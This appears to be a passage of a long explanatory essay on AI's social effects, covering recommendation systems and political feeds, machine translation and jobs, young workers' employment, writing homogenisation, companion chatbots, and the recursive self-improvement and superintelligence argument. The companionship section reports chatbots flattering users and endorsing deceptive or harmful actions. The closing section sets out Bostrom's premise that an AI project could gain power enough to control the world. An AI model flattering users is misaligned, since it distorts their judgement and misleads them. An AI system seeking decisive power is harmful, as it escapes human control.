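| Matrix factorisation, as in 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Titles chosen at random | −16% | −2.5% |

According to the model, a home page filled at random would keep 84% of engagement. Recommendations therefore play a much smaller role than the 80% share suggests, though losing even a few per cent of engagement would cost a company of this size a lot of money.

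The team checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix made certain categories of title more or less prominent for eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of where viewers would go correlated at 0.86 with what they actually did. The simulation assumes that people would trust a worse system as much as the present one, so it probably understates the losses. The 4% figure, though, may be too high, because it comes from a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation. All the researchers worked for Netflix or had been paid by it, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without the company's data.

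The same model helps to separate the effect of recommendations from the system's ability to predict what people would watch without them. People who receive a recommendation for a title are far more likely to watch it than an average user who does not. About 51% of that gap arises because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. The recommendation itself causes the rest, with 7% of the gap coming from the effect it would have on anyone and 42% from the chosen people responding to it more strongly than others would.

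### Hits and niches

Economists have long disagreed about whether recommendation systems concentrate demand on a few hits or spread it over many niche products. Hits generate the most data, so a system can recommend them with confidence, and those recommendations make them even bigger. But a good system can also find the few thousand people who would enjoy an obscure documentary.

Aridor and colleagues tested how improvements to Netflix's recommendation system changed what people watched, using 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement that Netflix's engineers released during the period. The improvements moved viewing away from the top 5% of titles, mostly to titles that were fairly popular but not hits. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost no viewing.

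The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share. Four titles with equal shares give 0.25, while one title with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. The index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for viewing. Total viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the titles people played suited them about as well as before, on average.

Their explanation is that a system falls back on hits when it lacks evidence about a viewer's other tastes. Better methods need less evidence, which helps films with a moderate audience, but films that hardly anyone has watched still provide too little. This fits the simulations, in which the older, cruder methods concentrated viewing much more than the current one. Recommendation systems can therefore push demand toward hits or away from them, depending on how good the systems are and what they are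 compared with. The engineers were trying to increase engagement, and the shift toward moderately popular titles was a side effect.

### Feeds and political opinions

A side effect like this matters more when the items are political posts. Much of the best evidence comes from three experiments. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts on X during the 2024 campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues switched X's own algorithm on for some users and off for others.

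| Experiment | Participants and length | Change to the feed | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More than 20,000 on each platform; three months | Algorithmic to chronological | No significant change in attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256; ten days, with a changed feed for seven | Fewer or more hostile political posts | About 2 degrees warmer or cooler towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
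| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206; seven weeks | Chronological to algorithmic | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759; seven weeks | Algorithmic to chronological | No significant change in attitudes |

On Facebook and Instagram, people whose feeds were no longer ranked by the algorithm spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change significantly. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes that two related experiments, which reduced posts from like-minded sources and reshared posts, did not change attitudes either. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers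 from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a research centre at New York University, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

The experiment's timing still caused a dispute. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. UCD, a co-author's university in Ireland, counts 63 of these emergency changes from around the start of November 2020, in the middle of the experiment. They reduced how much misinformation the comparison group saw. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal *Science* ran an editorial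 saying the changes might have affected the conclusions, but its editors did not think a correction was warranted. Meta replied that it had told the researchers about its actions.

The criticism most weakens the finding that Facebook's algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, since this may be true only of the emergency version. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the two feeds still differed a great deal. Even so, testing an unusually cautious algorithm cannot show that the ordinary one is harmless.

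Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X's feed without needing the platform's permission. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model, which checked posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence. For one group, the extension moved posts with at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. Another group saw extra posts of this kind. The researchers removed no posts, according to Northeastern University, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

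*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees in the group that saw fewer hostile posts (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and cooled by 2.48 degrees in the group that saw more (0.17 to 4.79). It equates these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Both intervals come close to zero, but the results are more convincing together than separately because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

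The X study by Gauthier and colleagues found that, among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching did not significantly change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities take much longer to change.

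### Why the results conflict

Guess and colleagues, who studied Facebook and Instagram, and Gauthier and colleagues, who studied X, both found that taking people off the algorithmic feed did not measurably change their politics. Only Gauthier and colleagues also tested moving people onto the algorithmic feed, and they found that this did have an effect on people's politics.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Someone who switches the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to, so its influence continues.

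This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and used X more for serious news. The researchers got the same results after adjusting for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. A better test would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other before they follow anyone.

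The results also conflict on hostility between parties, which changed in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues but not in the other two. The most likely reason is that their treatment was much more precise. It cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas switching between algorithmic and chronological feeds changes the mixture of news, entertainment and activism at once, and some of these changes may cancel out. Garcia (2023) wrote in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary on the Meta papers, that they exposed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. The later work on X suggests that these limits depend on which posts are moved.

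The experiments also cover different platforms, years and owners. Elon Musk had bought X the year before Gauthier and colleagues studied it, and they acknowledge that an owner's preferences may affect the results. Musk's ownership cannot fully explain them, since earlier research found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016. The claims that social media algorithms polarise people and that they have no political effect are both too general to be true.

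### Effects on people who are not in the experiment

All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If politicians and journalists learn that angry posts rank well and write more of them, both the treated group and the comparison group will see the angrier posts. Comparing the groups then won't reveal this effect, even if the ranking has made public debate worse for everyone.

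The same problem affects attempts to measure whether people benefit from a platform. Economists often ask how much money someone would need to give it up. Suppose a student would want $50 to leave Instagram for a month while all her friends stayed. The usual method counts this as a $50 benefit. But she might also pay $20 for everyone at her university, herself included, to leave together. In that case, much of the $50 would compensate her for being left out, which would happen only because the others use Instagram.

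In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used real payments to test whether TikTok and Instagram benefit college students. Both platforms appeared to benefit their users by the standard measure. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who do not use the platforms, the benefit became a loss. An earlier version of the paper reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

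A user who feels this way has no good way to fix the problem on her own, because leaving while others stay makes things worse for her. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that people are glad a platform exists, and a company that optimises for engagement cannot tell from its own data whether they are. College students may care more than other people about what their friends are doing, so the finding may not apply as strongly to everyone. The study also valued whole platforms, so it does not show how much of the loss comes from their recommendation systems.

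### Courts and regulators

Individuals cannot solve a collective problem by quitting, so some governments have begun to regulate how feeds are designed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users make such a feed their lasting choice, after a digital rights group complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back to the default feed.

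In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act. It objected to the personalised recommendations, endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications. If its final decision goes against the company, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

American law has left more to the courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that this protection did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died after trying it. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who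 said their apps had harmed her as a child. Her lawyers focused on how the companies had designed the apps, which allowed the case to go ahead despite Section 230.

The experiments give some reason to doubt the most popular remedy, a right to a chronological feed. That right would give people more control, but on Facebook and Instagram the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy material, and on X it did not reverse the change in opinions. A rule about what companies may optimise for would address the cause more directly, but it would be harder to write, and a government could abuse it to bury posts it disliked.

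Either remedy is possible because a company sets the system's objective and can change it. The system scores one item at a time without planning for an election, and the political effect comes from millions of these small decisions. This also makes the harm hard to prove, since a shift of two degrees on a survey scale gives no single user much to complain about. Courts can deal more easily with a child's death or illness than with a slight change in the opinions of a whole electorate, although the change in opinion may affect more people.

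## What have language tools done to trade, jobs and writing?

Language tools translate, write, summarise or answer questions in ordinary language, so they affect people's work more directly than recommendation systems do. Machine translation has the longest record, because millions of people used it for years before ChatGPT appeared. Economists have measured how much trade it made possible and how much work translators lost to it.

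### Translation and trade

In 2014 eBay introduced its own translation system for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. They could now search in Spanish for goods that American sellers had described in English, and read the listing titles in Spanish. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu compared American exports to these countries through eBay with exports to countries where the system had not changed.

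Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that translation raised exports to Latin America by 10.9%. For example, if those exports had grown by 15% after the change, but would otherwise have grown by 4% like exports elsewhere, translation would have raised them by about 11% (1.15/1.04). Their 2018 working paper put the increase at 17.5%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how they set up the comparison. It is more certain that translation had some effect, because exports rose most where translation should matter most, such as for listings with long titles. eBay supplied the data, and the researchers noted that at least one of them had a financial relationship to disclose.

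SciTechDaily quotes Erik Brynjolfsson as saying that the system increased trade as much as making the world 26% smaller would. This comparison holds only for eBay, where distance matters less than in most trade. Economists usually assume that trade falls in proportion to distance raised to some power, and his comparison implies a power of about 0.34. For ordinary trade the power is close to 1, so a 10.9% increase would correspond to a world only 10% smaller.

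The effect is still large for a modest technical improvement. The system used statistical methods that came before the transformer, and it replaced a general translation service that eBay already used for searches. Sellers did not have to reorganise anything to benefit, which is unusual for a new technology.

### Fewer jobs for translators

This new trade took very little work from translators, because an eBay seller would hardly pay one to describe a second-hand camera. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) studied the wider economy in *Lost in translation*. They compared local labour markets in the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010 and found that translator employment fell in areas where more people adopted Google Translate. Demand for foreign-language skills also fell in other occupations.

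A simple comparison between areas could be misleading. A city with many immigrants, for example, probably has more people using the app and more work for interpreters, which would hide some of the damage. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who had data on 695 local labour markets, therefore also used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs. This gave a result in the same direction, though nobody can fully test the assumption that no other connection exists.

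Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short magazine report on the research, links a slight increase in Google Translate use to 0.71% lower growth in translator jobs, with about 28,000 fewer positions in total. Because the estimate concerns growth, many of these are jobs that employers never created rather than dismissals. The total is large for an occupation with roughly 80,000 jobs in the country.

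Job advertisements offer only limited reassurance about translators' work. *Not lost in translation*, a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), used online job advertisements from ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Lightcast, the company that supplied the data, said in a press release, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), that translation apps had not reduced the number of advertisements. But many translators are freelancers, whose work never appears in a job advertisement. Translators may also have lost work even if demand held steady, because demand might otherwise have grown along with trade and migration.

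The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes how translators' pay began to fall relative to the average around 2010, about when growth in their numbers nearly stopped. Their numbers have fallen since newer AI tools arrived. For most of this period Google Translate was much worse than a professional, but many customers did not need professional quality. A tool can therefore reduce demand for an occupation long before it matches the people who work in it.

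### Assistants at work

Translation software often does the whole job for the customer, whereas assistants for office workers usually leave a person in charge. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of such an assistant, found large gains. It covered more than 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company, which gave them an assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies. Staff received it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

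Staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced staff improved by about 30%, while the best and most experienced became slightly faster but their work got slightly worse. Staff with the assistant performed as well after two months in the job as staff without it did after more than six. The assistant had learned from successful past conversations. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of evidence for the finance industry, repeats the researchers' explanation that the assistant partly spread the practices of stronger workers to weaker ones. This also explains why the strongest gained so little. The assistant was based on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

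In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had an average effect close to zero on workers' earnings and hours two years after the release of ChatGPT, and they could rule out average effects larger than one or two per cent. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that seemed especially suited to chatbots, including accountants, teachers and programmers. They linked the answers to official records and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the release.

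The two results are compatible because a large gain on one task can be a small gain for the whole job. If a chatbot halves the time someone spends writing letters, and letters take up 6% of their week, it saves 3% of their time. Danish users reported average savings of about this size. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the gain reached workers' pay. If 5% did, a 3% time saving would raise pay by 0.15%, or about €60 a year for someone who earns €40,000. That would be too small to detect in their data, so finding no change in pay does not mean the tools are useless.

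Saved time has little effect on pay for several reasons. An employer may not know who has saved time, and some workers use the saved time to take a longer break or do the same work more carefully. Chatbots also create new work. Teachers, for example, have to check whether pupils wrote their own essays. The customer-support company, by contrast, had fitted one tool to a job that is almost entirely answering questions. The Danish records run only to 2024, and until then most people used chatbots for single requests and few used agents.

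### Are young people losing their first jobs?

An average across all workers can hide losses among people just starting out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from the American company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how suitable their tasks are for language models, and divided them into five groups.

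Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The study's widely known earlier figures of 13% and 16% came from a different calculation. By the present method, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

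The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly work through tasks with Claude. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations, and employers are generally slow to cut pay.

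Customer service is one of the occupations where young people's employment fell, even though novices gained most from the assistant in the earlier study. A novice who handles 30% more calls is more valuable, but a firm with a fixed number of calls needs 23% fewer novices. Firms would keep the same number only if cheaper service led to 30% more calls. Cheaper translation did create new business on eBay, but customers are unlikely to call about a broken router more often just because the company can answer more cheaply.

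Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, partly because education may explain some of it. In regressions that compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap is 18 percentage points, and it falls to 9 points when they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The lower figure is better if something else has harmed the job market for graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be harming graduates because it has learned what colleges teach, in which case accounting for education would also remove part of AI's effect.

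The gap was also much smaller in a national survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 percentage points there, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey, in their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. ADP's customers are also larger than the average firm, so the 19% is not an estimate for the whole country.

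### The remote-work explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies have blamed AI for the effects of working from home. New staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, which is harder from home, so firms may prefer people who already know the work. The occupations most suited to remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77).

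Researchers could mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Suppose remote work reduces the share of new hires who are juniors by 6 percentage points in jobs that can be done remotely, and AI has no effect. If 80% of AI-exposed jobs and 20% of other jobs can be done remotely, the junior share will fall by 4.8 points in the exposed jobs and 1.2 points in the others. Anyone who compared the jobs only by their exposure to AI would wrongly attribute the 3.6-point difference to AI.

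Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they tested AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of an occupation's new hires, compared with low exposure. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors.

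Fortune (2026) quotes the management scholar Peter Cappelli, who objects that the paper has "only very indirect measures of remote work and even less measures of AI use". His objection applies less to the test with advertised jobs, which measures what firms offered. It does apply to AI use, because a score for what a language model could do in an occupation does not show whether any employer uses one. The payroll study has the same weakness.

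When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work in their own data, the gap shrank from 18 points to 15. Remote work also cannot easily explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs that had to be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the researchers followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share. The disagreement therefore comes partly from differences in the data and in the definition of a junior, which one study based on age and the other on seniority.

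The timing fits neither explanation well. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. Payroll records suggest this may be because exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, and by November 2022 they had only returned to their earlier position relative to other jobs. But the gap then kept widening until June 2026, long after most firms had settled their remote-work policies. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson works, acknowledges that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other forces probably caused the earlier part.

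Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. The Forked Lightning newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which machines could then take over. If so, it may be impossible to say exactly how much of the decline each caused.

### What happened to the graduates of 2026?

If the decline in hiring had left many young people without work, the effect should have appeared in the unemployment figures by the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such an effect in the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official American unemployment rate. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points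 higher than in the rest of the year.

They found no jump in unemployment among young graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Some graduates want a job but have not searched recently enough to count as unemployed. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

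This contradicts the payroll study less than it seems to. In November 2022, about 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A fall of 11% there and a rise of 10% elsewhere would leave young people's total employment at 0.57 × 0.89 + 0.43 × 1.10, or 98% of its earlier level. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job is missing from programming employment but is not counted as unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed but 42% were underemployed, working in jobs that do not usually need a degree. High underemployment is an old problem, however, and the figure alone cannot show that AI has made it worse.

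The table sets out what each kind of data can measure.

| Study | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time jobs, by age and occupation, in firms that used ADP throughout | Jobs at new firms and most very small ones; what happened to people whom firms did not hire |
| Lambert and Schindler | Juniors as a share of new hires, and advertisements that ask for little experience | The number of junior jobs, since the share also falls when firms hire more senior people |
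| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates who have no job but want one | A change in the kind of work graduates do; small effects, because the survey reaches few recent graduates |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours of Danish chatbot users and non-users | Effects that reach both groups, such as a general fall in hiring |

The gap may be widening more slowly, according to the newest payroll figures, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated in October 2026. Among women aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year since November 2022, while in the least exposed fifth it has grown by 1.3% a year. That difference of 5.8 points narrowed to 1.8 in the past year, mainly because employment in the least exposed fifth began to shrink too. For men the difference fell from 5.2 points to 4.2. The least exposed fifth employs few people, so its figures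 could easily change direction again.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, such as programming and customer service, since about 2024. Most of the evidence comes from the payroll records, and the 19% gap is more likely to overstate AI's effect than to understate it. There is no good evidence yet that AI has raised unemployment among young people as a whole.

### More similar writing

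Language tools also change the text that people produce. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some used only their own ideas, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Readers who did not know about the AI rated the assisted stories as better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers improved most. But the assisted stories were more similar to one another.

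Language models may make people's writing more alike because of how developers train them. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Only the version with further training made the essays more alike. Training on human ratings rewards the kind of answer that most raters like, so a model learns to avoid unusual ones. Developers train nearly all commercial chatbots this way.

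AI writing tools may erode the writing styles of some countries more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) gave Indian and American participants an autocomplete tool based on GPT-4o. The Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans', even when they described their own food and festivals.

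All three experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and lasted at most a few sessions, so they cannot show whether people's unassisted writing changes over the years. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for change outside the laboratory in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searching more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers for words whose use suddenly exceeded the earlier trend. Words such as "delves" had become so common that language models must have helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses assisted abstracts that lack these words.

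Whether this similarity matters depends on the text. Biomedical abstracts that sound alike do little harm, and researchers who are not native English speakers have gained a great deal from the tools. Similar ideas are a greater loss than similar phrasing. Each writer in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had good reason to accept the AI's help, but readers as a group ended up with less variety. As with Instagram, one person quitting would not solve the problem.

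### Companionship and flattery

Most forecasts about AI concerned work, war or science, and few people expected that millions would talk to chatbots for company. An early hint came in the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions, as a psychotherapist might. He was alarmed when people confided in it, including some who knew exactly how it worked.

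Talking to a companion chatbot seems to reduce loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that it helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The experiments lasted a week at most.

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT, based on GPT-4o, every day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Those who used it most were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or voice, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked for longer, so the result does not establish that heavy use makes people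 lonely.

Flattery is easier to trace to a cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun praising almost anything users wrote, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. YouTube had made a similar mistake when it ranked videos by clicks.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, some discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model and others with a more critical one. Those who received flattery became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted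 the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

That preference gives companies a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery. Developers have since trained newer models to agree less readily, so the 50% figure may no longer hold for those models. But a developer that relies on users' ratings will find it hard to remove flattery altogether, because flattery distorts the judgement of the people giving the ratings.

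## What does the superintelligence scenario assume?

Recommendation systems and language tools changed society one product or occupation at a time. The superintelligence scenario predicts a much larger change, starting with AI taking over AI research. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

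In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a project that developed superintelligence well before its rivals might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to control the world.

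The full argument has four premises:

- AI comes to do AI research.
- The returns to that research do not fall too fast.
- Greater capability converts into economic and political power.
- An early lead lasts.

Good's intelligence explosion requires only that AI does the research and that the research keeps producing better AI. Bostrom's conclusion also depends on the premises about power and leads, so someone can expect an explosion without expecting anyone to rule the world.

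### Can AI do AI research?

AI researchers choose questions, design experiments, write code, run it on thousands of chips and decide what the results mean. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London calls it "nonsense" that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. In one attempt described in the article, an AI system ran four rounds of training experiments on another language model and improved that model's scores only modestly.

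Bentley's conditions apply to an AI that works without people, but research can speed up long before AI reaches that point. People could go on building chips and approving experiments while AI did the rest. The disagreement is partly about words. METR (2026) notes that some writers reserve "recursive self-improvement" for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people, while others use it for any feedback from an AI's abilities to its own improvement. Feedback of this looser kind is already happening.

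Anthropic has published the most detail about how its work has changed. Its *When AI builds itself* says that staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then took short snippets from chatbots, and later had agents write entire files. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

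Deciding what to try in research is harder to hand over to AI than coding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact share.

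AI agents have done less well when people have already made the easy improvements. In one competition, programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models work on a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. In this comparison, a more capable model is a taller robot, and people are still needed to pick the apples it cannot reach.

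### Do the returns fall too fast?

Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reduces this to a single number, r.

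Their model is about software, meaning how much capability developers can get from a fixed amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. The number r is how many times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

To double capability, researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But if AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as productive. The time per doubling is therefore multiplied by 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

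With r = 1.3, this factor is 0.85, so each doubling takes about 15% less time than the last. With r = 0.7, it is 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000 times the capability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.1 months | 3.2 months | 1.4 months | 2.7 years |
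| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |

At r = 1.3, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. No physical system could achieve that, so r would have to fall at some point, and people disagree about how much capability would increase before then. At r = 1, growth is merely exponential. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, points out that exponential growth isn't necessarily an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1% interest also grows exponentially. A doubling every six months would still transform software within a few years.

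The best available estimate of r is close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues get it by comparing two growth rates. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs, mainly staff and computing for experiments, also roughly tripled. Both figures are rough, and a modest error in either would change whether r is above or below 1, so the estimate doesn't settle the question.

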